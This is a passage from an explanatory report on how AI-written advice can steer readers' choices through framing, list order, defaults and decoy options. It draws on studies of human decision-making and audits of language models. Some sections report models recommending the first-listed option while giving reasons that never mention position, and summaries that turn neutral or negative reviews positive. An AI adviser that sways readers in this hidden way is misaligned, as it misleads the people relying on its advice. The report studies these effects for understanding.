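| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
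| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |

More information seems to have helped most of the models, but most of the added details counted against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the card describing the worst case. Models tend to gamble under loss wording, and the cards pushed them back towards the certain option. The gap between wordings could therefore shrink even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording. The prompt also differed between the two conditions, because a model with no cards answered in a single turn.

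Without cards, some models' gaps also differed by up to 50 points between paraphrases with the same numbers and frame. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. The models may have recognised it from the many published copies of the disease problem, or reacted to the mention of deaths, but under either explanation a single vignette is a poor test of an adviser.

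In the same study, 198 students at Pennsylvania State University completed the original four scenarios. Across all 792 decisions, they chose the certain option 67% of the time under gain wording and 56% under loss wording, a difference of 11 percentage points. The difference was 19 points (95% interval 8 to 30) when students had opened no cards or one card, and there was no clear difference when they had opened more. However, every student read the outbreak and fund scenarios in gain wording first, then the storm and wildfire scenarios in loss wording, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of topic and tiredness. Students also chose how many cards to open, and opened fewer in the later scenarios, so the results don't show that reading more protects people from framing.

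Models that reason step by step before answering may be less affected by wording in this kind of problem. Chandramouli and Gernand tested none, but they cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss wording. The same doesn't seem to hold for advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their recommendations in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases respectively. One difference is that a gamble problem forces a choice between two options, while an adviser can answer "uncertain".

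### What AI-written wording does to readers

The published version of the study by Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects people, which the first version had only assumed. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy each product. The study used only cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Participants said they would buy the product about 84% of the time after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original, a difference of 32 points. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

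The share of people who would buy rose from 52% to 84%, which is a large effect. The published abstract and UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, both wrongly describe this as people being 32% more likely to buy. The increase is 32 percentage points, or about 62%. The announcement mentions that the researchers picked extreme examples, but omits how rarely summaries make a review positive when it wasn't already. In the four models for which Alessa and colleagues broke down the changes, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. If the 32-point shift applied to all of those, it would raise purchases by about 1 point across all reviews, and the more frequent changes from positive to neutral would tend to reduce them.

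The test also doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A summary is shorter than a review and may leave out some complaints, so readers may have responded correctly to the text they saw. The test does show that readers did not reliably correct for the change, which would have been difficult without the original.

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, came closer to isolating presentation. In two experiments with 529 participants in total, people stated what they wanted in an instant coffee or a hotel, and a recommender system offered them options that matched. A language model wrote an explanation for each option, and participants were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of explanation:

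- the match with their preferences, and nothing about sustainability;
- the match, plus the sustainability facts stated plainly;
- the same facts, worded to frame the sustainable option favourably;
- the same facts, presented with a descriptive social norm, which is a statement about what other people do.

Stating the facts plainly did not change what people chose compared with leaving them out. People chose the sustainable option 69% of the time with favourable framing and 67% with the social norm, both significantly more often than with preferences alone. The pattern held for both coffee and hotels. Plain disclosure did make people rate the explanations more highly, so asking readers whether an explanation was helpful is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them.

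The comparison between the plain and framed versions is the most relevant to AI advisers because both gave the same underlying facts. The effect of the social norm is harder to interpret because what other customers choose is itself information. Participants were probably also easy to sway in this setting. Every option already suited them, so many would have had little reason to prefer one over another, and a bad choice of coffee has minor consequences. A patient choosing between surgery and a lifelong drug has more reason to look past the wording. Halimeh and colleagues also instructed their model to produce the framing, so the result measures how far deliberate framing can sway readers, not how often an ordinary adviser frames its text this way.

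### Length and confidence

An adviser can emphasise a recommendation by writing more about it. In 2025 Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. Participants read a model's answer to a question with its explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. When they read the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the language of the explanations to match the model's own estimate of its accuracy, participants' estimates became more accurate.

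A short phrase expressing doubt can make people less likely to accept the same answer from an AI. In their 2024 study *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. In a 2025 follow-up, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

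Participants in these experiments used length and confidence to judge whether a single answer was correct. In a plan, length and tone can also vary between parts, as when the clinic's adviser gives survival far more space than nerve damage. If readers take length as a sign of reliability, they may also take it as a sign of importance, and so give the nerve damage too little weight. Testing this would require plans that contain the same facts but divide the space between benefits and harms differently, and a measure of whether people adopt them. The experiments by Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues measured belief in an answer instead, so they don't show how far this kind of emphasis shifts people's choices, if at all.

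## How far does the order of options and arguments shift the choice?

An adviser that words every fact evenly and gives each the same space still has to put something first. Order can affect the reader's choice in two ways. Some readers stop before the end, so more people see the early items than the late ones. Readers who reach the end usually form an opinion along the way, so the effect of each fact depends on what they already think by then.

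Suppose the clinic's adviser lists five drugs, and 30% of the remaining readers stop reading after each one. Everyone sees the first drug, 70% see the second, and 24% see the fifth. If readers are equally likely to enquire about any drug they see, the first will get about four times as many enquiries as the fifth. An order effect caused by stopping early always favours the top of the list, and it disappears if the list is short enough for everyone to finish.

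Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn modelled the other process in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a reader has a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as a patient's belief that surgery is right for her, and adjusts it after each fact. In a simple version, a fact of strength *s* changes the belief as follows:

- favourable fact: new belief = old belief + *s* × (1 − old belief)
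- unfavourable fact: new belief = old belief − *s* × old belief

The full model also multiplies each adjustment by a constant for how strongly the person reacts to favourable or unfavourable evidence. Here that constant is 1. Suppose the patient starts at 0.5, and the survival benefit and the nerve damage each have a strength of 0.4.

| Order | Start | After first fact | After second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
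| Survival benefit, then nerve damage | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Nerve damage, then survival benefit | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The same two facts leave her leaning against surgery in one order and towards it in the other. The last fact has more influence because an unfavourable fact removes a fixed share of the existing belief, so it removes more when the belief is high. The gap in final belief between the two orders is the product of the two strengths (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), so order matters much less for weak facts. With strengths of 0.1, the gap would be 0.01.

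Fading attention can reverse the result. If the patient is tired and gives the second fact only half its weight, she ends at 0.56 when the survival benefit comes first and at 0.44 when the nerve damage comes first, so the first fact has more influence. Hogarth and Einhorn expected the last item to weigh more when people give an opinion after every item, and the first to weigh more when people read something short and simple and judge it only at the end. *Evaluating Information Quality of Revised Patient Education Information on Colonoscopy* cites a classic experiment in which people remembered the first and last items on a list best, so a risk in the middle of a long plan may be the easiest to forget.

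### Ballots, working papers and search results

Ballots provide some of the best evidence on order because some governments randomise it. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008), Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai studied California's statewide elections from 1978 to 2002, in which a lottery determined the order of names. Order had the most effect where voters had the least other information. Being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by about 3 percentage points in nonpartisan races and by 1 to 3 points for major-party candidates in primaries. It had no detectable effect for major-party candidates in general elections, probably because most voters were choosing a party and could find it anywhere on the ballot.

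Specialists respond to order too, at least when they skim. The US National Bureau of Economic Research emails economists a weekly list of new working papers, and for years the order was effectively random. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and later citations. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of subscribers opened a typical paper, about 13% would open the first one. The researchers suggest that busy readers concentrate on the first few entries. A specialist who has to approve a single treatment plan is in a different position, with no long list to skim.

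The largest reported effects come from search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked people who were undecided about an election to research the candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but the top results favoured one candidate for some people and the rival for others. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, the 2015 work included five randomised experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and showed that biased results can shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication, reports that the 80% applies only to some demographic groups.

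Epstein and Robertson's percentages measure growth in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate, relative to the number before the search, not differences in percentage points. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports 44.1% for 208 people who saw biased rankings. If half of them favoured that candidate at the start, support rose from 50% to 72%, a gain of 22 points. Comparing rankings biased towards one candidate with rankings biased towards the other would then give a shift of 44 points (72% against 28%).

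The same experiment suggests that the rankings worked by influencing which pages people read. People opened about four results each, so many probably read mostly one side. Their average impression of the favoured candidate hardly changed, from 7.10 to 6.90, while their impression of the rival fell from 7.07 to 4.42, which would be reasonable for people who had read only critical pages about the rival.

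If stopping early explains the result, order should matter much less once people see a balanced selection of pages. Tim Draws and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Is Not What We Ordered* by showing people with mild opinions on debated topics search results that were balanced overall, and varying how strongly the order favoured one side. Opinions changed by similar amounts under every order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined. Hotel bookings also fit this explanation. In *The Power of Rankings*, Raluca Ursu (2018) used data from the travel site Expedia in which some customers saw hotels in random order. A higher position brought a hotel more clicks, but had no effect on whether customers booked a hotel they had clicked on.

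In long lists, order works much like omission because many readers don't see the later options. Noticing that the order is biased does not necessarily protect readers. In one of Epstein and Robertson's experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognised the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest did. However, the experimenters did not control who noticed, and people who read the top results most closely may have been the most likely both to spot the bias and to absorb the arguments.

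### Risks before or after benefits

The clinic's patient is choosing between two options on a single page, so the order of the arguments is more of a concern than whether she stops reading early. In two medical experiments, the information that came last had more influence. *Presenting Risks and Benefits to Patients*, by George Bergus, Irwin Levin and Arthur Elstein (2002), found that patients could rate a treatment less favourably when they read about its risks after its benefits, though not for every treatment tested. In *Testing Whether Decision Aids Introduce Cognitive Biases* (2010), Peter Ubel and colleagues gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer a guide to tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk. Those who read about the drug's risks first viewed it more favourably than those who read about its benefits first. The difference disappeared when the guide also described other health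 risks the women faced.

These results match the simple version of the belief-adjustment model, but they concern people's opinions of a treatment rather than their decisions to adopt it. A shift in someone's opinion of a drug may not be large enough to change whether she accepts it.

No order is neutral, and human writers don't all use the same one. *Nocebo effects and participant information leaflets* examined 33 leaflets for potential participants in UK clinical trials, and 21 of them put adverse effects before benefits. If readers give more weight to the last item, that order makes the trial look better, even though putting the harms first may seem more cautious.

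### How input order changes an adviser's recommendation

An AI adviser often receives its options as a list, such as search results or database records. The order of that list can affect what it recommends, just as the opening of a source text can influence an AI summary too much.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) measured how list position affected the recommendations of twelve models. Each model made 3,024 choices between five invented hotels, with the rating, price, list position and other features assigned at random. A hotel listed second was 2.1 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one listed first, and a hotel listed fifth was 3.7 points less likely. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised the chance by 31.6 points. Being listed first helped a hotel as much as a price cut of about $12 a night.

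The average advantage of first place over the other four positions was 2.9 points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, while most of the other models were nearly neutral. If every model counts equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.9 points, and the average for the other eleven is below 1 point. A clinic therefore needs to test the model it uses, and retest it after an update. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a study of AI shopping agents, also found large position effects that differed between models.

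Position seems to matter most when little else separates the options, as on the ballot. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other cues were weak. When there were no cues and the prices were equal, every model almost always took the first product. But a 10% price difference between two identical products was enough to override position for GPT-4o, which bought the more expensive one only 1% of the time. When the options are equally good, position bias does little harm to the reader, though it can harm whoever supplies the second option. It can also harm the reader if the options differ in a way the model hasn't noticed.

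Some models refuse to choose between equivalent options. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) adapted Solomon Asch's 1946 experiment, in which the same personality traits made a better impression when the good ones came first. The models were asked to choose between two job candidates described with the same adjectives in different orders. Claude refused every time, pointing out that the candidates had the same characteristics. An adviser that tells a patient two drugs are equivalent would give her better information than one that picks the drug at the top of its list.

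In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), open models increasingly chose early answers and missed correct ones that came late as the list of options grew. The questions had up to 160 possible answers and included medical diagnoses. A language model receives the whole list at once, so the decline in accuracy can't come from stopping partway through, as a person does. The length of the text doesn't fully explain it either, because adding irrelevant text to the prompt did not reproduce the decline. Running the same question with the options in several different orders and combining the answers raised accuracy with 160 options by roughly 20 points.

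Position effects are much larger when an AI agent decides what to look at. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave three models customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each model received a list of the customer's orders or reservations and could open them one at a time. Li and colleagues then reversed the list. When the models had no instructions about which record to open first, the share of runs in which a model chose the record originally at the top fell by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. For one model in the shop tasks, it fell from 96.7% to zero.

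The agent was only choosing which record to inspect, a much weaker commitment than a recommendation because it could still open the others. When explicitly told to start with a particular record, it almost always did, whichever order the records were in. Opening the top record first is sensible when nothing in the task favours another. It becomes a problem for advice if the agent stops as soon as it finds something adequate. If the clinic's adviser searches a database of treatments this way, the patient may never hear about a better option further down, and nothing in the adviser's final text will show her that it stopped early.

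### How readers treat an adviser's list

A model's ranking can partly reflect the order in which it received the options. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank films for a user, first from one list and then from the same list reversed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 for 10 films and 0.47 for 30, where 1 means identical rankings. About 17% of pairs of films changed relative order in the shorter list, and about 27% in the longer one. Part of this may be random variation, since a model can rank the same list differently each time. Asking the model to pick one film at a time raised the correlations to 0.75 and 0.69, but this made its book recommendations less accurate.

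Readers may take a list as a ranking by merit, even if the adviser didn't intend one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public on AI answers about vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence. Participants pointed out that the lists common in AI answers can imply an unintended order of importance. Focus groups with twenty people can't show how common this problem is.

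Experience with search engines may strengthen the assumption. Most searches are for simple facts, and the top result usually has the right answer, so people learn to trust it. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* offers this as the reason search rankings influence people more than other lists do. Trusting the top result is reasonable when a search engine sorts by relevance, but it misleads readers when an adviser has kept a database's alphabetical order.

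An invented example shows how the two stages combine. Suppose the adviser lists two equally good drugs, and puts drug A at the top 60% of the time when A comes first in its database and 40% of the time when A comes second. Suppose 70% of patients choose the drug at the top of the list. Then 54% of patients choose A if it comes first in the database (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), and 46% choose it if it comes second. The database order therefore shifts choices by 8 percentage points, which is the adviser's position effect (60% − 40% = 20 points) multiplied by the patients' (70% − 30% = 40 points, or 0.4).

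The combined effect is smaller than either effect alone, but it doesn't average out across patients, because the database order is the same for everyone and favours the same drug every time. The adviser may also write a persuasive reason for its top choice, which could make the combined effect larger than the product of the two. That reason is unlikely to mention that position influenced the choice. In the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, at most 0.7% of the models' stated reasons mentioned position.

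Earlier readers' choices can also affect the order that later readers see. In the Music Lab experiments of 2006, people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs, and success became more unequal and less predictable when they could see how often others had downloaded each song. The effect was stronger when the site sorted the songs by downloads than when it showed them in a random grid. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), and sorting by popularity made the outcome less predictable for 12 of 13 models. An adviser that ranks treatments by how often earlier patients chose them could turn an accidental early lead into a lasting one.

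No published experiment seems to have varied the order of options in an AI-written list and measured which option human readers chose, though two studies come close.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied whether people read an AI summary before or after a product's customer reviews. The 278 participants judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and gave their opinion after each source. AI summaries had more influence when they came first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. Neither result fits the belief-adjustment model, which predicts that the last source weighs more when people give an opinion at every stage. One reason may be that a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, whereas reviews add detail to a summary. If so, the difference is partly a sensible response to repetition.

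*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of AI ordering in a catalogue rather than in written advice. In the study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. Some saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order chosen by ChatGPT, and some in an order that ChatGPT had personalised for them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. It could still have changed which items they chose, because one popular thriller can replace another without affecting either measure. The result also may not apply to a patient choosing a single treatment, who doesn't have the same reason to keep browsing as someone picking at least ten films for pleasure.

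## How strong are defaults, recommendations and the choice of options shown?

An adviser can go further than listing an option first by making it the default. The clinic's consent form may arrive with the surgery box already ticked, or an AI assistant may write that it will book the operation unless the patient objects. In published experiments, defaults have larger average effects than wording, although researchers disagree about how far to trust these averages.

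*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites two well-known results. Among new employees, 86% joined a retirement plan when it was the default, compared with 50% when it was not. In a study of organ donation, 82% of participants chose to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when there was no default. So almost all of the 40-point shift came from the default against donating. The default in favour added only 3 points, because most people were willing to donate anyway.

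### How a default works

A default can influence a choice by saving effort, by implying a recommendation, or by becoming the point from which people judge the alternatives.

Keeping a default requires no action, so people should be more likely to keep it when switching takes more effort. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. Defaults can also save mental effort, because a reader who sees a ticked box may only consider whether that option is good enough, without comparing it with the others.

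The recommendation implied by a default works like the clue that Sher and McKenzie find in a doctor's wording. Its effect should therefore depend on trust, and it tends to weaken when people suspect that whoever set the default has different aims from theirs.

The third route relies on the idea from prospect theory that losses weigh more than gains. Suppose a patient choosing between surgery and a drug values the extra survival from surgery at 5 and avoiding its drawbacks at 6, and counts losses double. If the drug is the default, she would gain 5 and lose 12 by switching to surgery. If surgery is the default, she would gain 6 and lose 10 by switching to the drug. She keeps the default either way, although with no default she would narrowly prefer the drug.

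A different change to the form would remove each of these effects. Requiring every patient to tick a box removes the saving in effort, and telling patients that a coin toss decided which box came ticked removes the implied recommendation. If a plan takes effect only when the reader adopts it, much of the saving in effort is already gone. But labelling one option "recommended" still implies an endorsement, and describing surgery as "your current plan" still sets a reference point.

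### The average effect of a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Every study compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83), about twice Kühberger's average for framing. In the 38 results with a yes-or-no outcome, the average shift was 27 percentage points.

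Effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant and negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold weaker preferences about products, but they did not measure this directly.

They also had two trained raters score, from 0 to 2, how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three routes. Each extra point for implied endorsement was associated with an effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. Designs that made the default look like the existing state of affairs had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger, though this result was less certain. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, so this is little evidence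 about defaults that are difficult to change, such as those that require a notarized form. The ratings are also guesses about what participants were thinking.

People who clearly understand a simple choice may ignore a default. In *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, participants chose between a selfish division of money (90 for themselves and 10 for someone else) and an equal one (70 each). In one version of the experiment, 43.8% chose the selfish division when it was the default, and 36.2% chose it when the equal division was the default. In the other version, the figures were 46.7% and 47.4%. Neither difference in participants' first choices was statistically significant.

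Defaults can also affect serious decisions. In 2013 Scott Halpern and colleagues reported an experiment in which seriously ill patients completed real advance directives, the documents that set out what care a person wants near the end of life. When the form had comfort-oriented care already selected, 77% chose it, compared with 61% when nothing was selected and 43% when life-extending care was selected. The 34-point difference between the two defaults is larger than the average in the meta-analysis, despite the very high stakes. Many patients may have had no settled preference on a question they had rarely considered, and the same is likely true of someone choosing between surgery and a lifelong drug.

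A default can also annoy people who feel pushed. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026) found that stating a reason for the default reduced this resistance and encouraged purchases of green products. An AI adviser can easily write a plausible reason for any default.

### The dispute over averages

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that doesn't forbid any of them or change their costs much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 450 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62 before the correction.

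They also found signs of publication bias, in which studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. Suppose a nudge has no effect, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. By chance, about one trial in 40 will show a significant effect in the expected direction. With groups of this size, a difference must be at least 0.39 standard deviations to be significant. If journals publish only those trials, every published result will look convincing, and the average published effect will be about 0.47 standard deviations.

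A correction for publication bias has to estimate the missing results from the pattern of the published ones. For example, small studies are more likely than large ones to find large effects by chance, so if the small studies in a literature report much bigger effects, some small studies with weaker results are probably missing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several such corrections, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. They ran the analysis on all the results, then on only the most precise result from each study.

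| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as labels and social norms | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

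The title of their article overstates the results in its table. For nudges as a whole, the full data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a non-zero one. The most precise results alone favoured a non-zero average by about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence. Both analyses favoured zero only for information and assistance, by at least 8 to 1.

Even if the average effect were zero, many nudges could still work, if others did nothing or backfired. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrected models imply wide variation around their averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the analysis by Maier and colleagues and 0.5 in a re-analysis by Szászi and colleagues. Those models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero would mean that many negative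 results went unpublished. But the same data could come from a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire, and the published results aren't enough to determine which distribution is right.

Replication Index then averages only the positive part of each fitted curve and gets 0.26 and 0.44. Leaving out the negative part makes nudges look more reliable than they are. Any curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a positive half that averages about 0.40, even though half of its nudges backfire, and someone planning a new default doesn't know whether it will be one of those. A different method, which doesn't assume a bell curve and uses only the positive results, gives 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

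*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test changes in how public services present choices, so no trial was left out for having an uninteresting result. Across those 126 trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable academic trials, the average was 8.7 points. The typical academic trial had 484 people in its treatment group, against about 10,000 in the government trials, and could reliably detect only effects above 6.3 points.

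In the final, 2022 version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For instance, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calls both the raw and the corrected averages for nudging meaningless because they pool results that cannot sensibly be compared, and *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) extends the objection to the 8.7-point figure. The Mertens data, for example, include a cafeteria study in which customers ate more on days with larger portions. However it is measured, that effect does not help predict how a ticked box will change a patient's choice of treatment. It is the largest in the collection, at 3.08 standard deviations, mainly because customers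 who cleared their plates all got the same score, which left little variation to divide by. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

### What the dispute means for defaults

DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults from both sides of their comparison. The nudge units had tested only two default changes, both in one trial, because institutional rules largely prevented them from changing defaults. The fall from 8.7 to 1.4 points therefore applies to reminders, simpler letters and similar changes. DellaVigna and Linos expect defaults to have larger effects.

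Maier and colleagues estimated the effect of defaults only as part of a "structure" group, which also includes changes to the effort an option requires and to the range of options on offer. By the conversion used earlier for framing effects, the group's corrected estimate of 0.12 would be a shift of about 5 percentage points, and the top of its interval, 0.43, would be about 19. On this analysis, the average effect in the group could be zero or substantial.

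Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their collection of studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adding eight hypothetical missing studies would raise the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. But they acknowledge that their methods are unreliable when true effects vary this much, so the check does not show that the published average is free from publication bias.

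A more recent synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, described in Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025), covered more than 1,600 studies and again found that the average effect of nudging was indistinguishable from zero after correction. It also found no reliable way to predict which nudges would succeed, and rated most of the meta-analyses poor in quality.

A 27-point shift is therefore probably too high a forecast for a new default. Zero is a poor forecast too, because several individual results show large effects on real decisions. These results don't depend on any method of averaging, and some of the clearest involve doctors.

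### Defaults in electronic prescribing

In 2016, Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported the effect of changing a default in the prescribing software at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. After the change, doctors who ordered a brand-name drug would prescribe its generic equivalent unless they ticked a box asking the pharmacy to dispense the drug as written. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from 75.3% to 98.4% almost immediately. The study compared periods before and after the change, but a gradual trend would not easily explain a sudden jump of 23 percentage points.

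Doctors had little reason to resist that default, since the generic contains the same active ingredient. They are more likely to have an opinion about how many opioid painkillers a patient takes home. In 2018 Alexander Chiu and colleagues described a hospital network that lowered the pre-filled quantity for prescriptions after surgery from 30 pills to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20, which means many doctors prescribed fewer pills than before but still more than the new default.

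In a study published in 2020, Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues randomised the default number of tablets in the prescribing software of two emergency departments. At different times the software suggested 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or left the field blank. Each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, so raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two. The effect is dependable, but doctors evidently overrode most of the ten-tablet increase.

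*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers 24 changes to hospital software, nine of them defaults. Care improved in 19 of the 24, and in 13 of the 14 from studies without a high risk of bias. These counts combine defaults with other changes and don't show how large the improvements were. Hospitals also chose these settings to improve care. A default that favours the worse treatment could be just as easy to accept, though doctors might notice it more often.

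### Adding an option

The list of options can affect the choice even without a recommendation or a default. Suppose the clinic's adviser compares two treatments. A works for 90% of patients and requires six visits a year, while B works for 70% and requires two. The adviser then adds a third, D, which works for 85% and requires eight visits. D is worse than A on both counts, so nobody should choose it, but it is worse than B only in the number of visits.

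Some readers choose by counting how many comparisons each option wins. When the page shows only A and B, they tie at one each, because A is better on success and B is better on visits. Adding D changes the count.

| | Wins on success rate | Wins on visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90%, six visits) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B (70%, two visits) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D (85%, eight visits) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If 30% of readers choose this way and the other 70% have firm preferences, split equally between A and B, then A's share rises from 50% to 65%. Replacing D with a treatment that works for 65% of patients and requires three visits would instead lower A's share to 35%, because that treatment is worse than B on both counts. The adviser could therefore shift A's share by 30 points by choosing which useless option to include.

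Marketing researchers call D a decoy. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the effect in 1982, and it attracted attention because it breaks a basic rule of consistent choice. If each reader has a fixed ranking of A and B, adding a third option can reduce the number of readers who choose A but cannot increase it.

The decoy effect depends on how people see the options. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found decoy effects when the options were rows of numbers, but mostly not when people saw pictures or tried the products. This limits the effect more in shops than in written plans, since advisers often compare treatments using numbers. Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman found in 1999 that decoys could also influence doctors' choices between drugs.

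Adding an option can make another one look moderate. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and one at about $240, and they split evenly. When the list also included a camera at about $470, 57% chose the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. An adviser that presents a mild, a moderate and an aggressive plan may produce the same pattern, so the choice of extremes helps determine which plan looks moderate.

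It may be partly sensible to let the options shown influence a choice. Someone who knows little about cameras can learn from seeing a $470 model that $240 isn't extravagant, and a patient can learn from a list of plans what doctors consider normal. The patient's inference fails if the adviser added an aggressive plan only to make the list look complete.

Offering people more new options can also lead them to choose none of them. In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family doctors about a patient with a painful arthritic hip who was about to see a surgeon. Some doctors learned that there was one drug he had not yet tried, and others that there were two. They could refer him to the surgeon with or without starting a new drug. Doctors who had two drugs to choose from were 19 percentage points less likely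 to prescribe one.

A second drug cannot make the first one worse, so it shouldn't reduce the number of doctors who prescribe a drug. Redelmeier and Shafir attribute the drop to the difficulty of choosing between two similar drugs, which doctors could avoid by referring the patient without prescribing either. They found related effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding which patient should have surgery first. The doctors were answering questionnaires, and they might think longer about a real patient, but they might also have less time.

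A longer list of options isn't automatically fairer. If the clinic's adviser adds a second, nearly identical drug, that could push patients towards surgery because surgery now stands out, but leaving the drug out would withhold a real alternative. The adviser could instead present the two drugs as versions of a single option, and leave the choice between them until the patient has decided against surgery.

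### Directives and flags from an AI

Most AI advice doesn't preselect an option, but it often recommends one. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether such recommendations affect people's decisions when the AI is biased. They had 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, all concerning men in mental health emergencies. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

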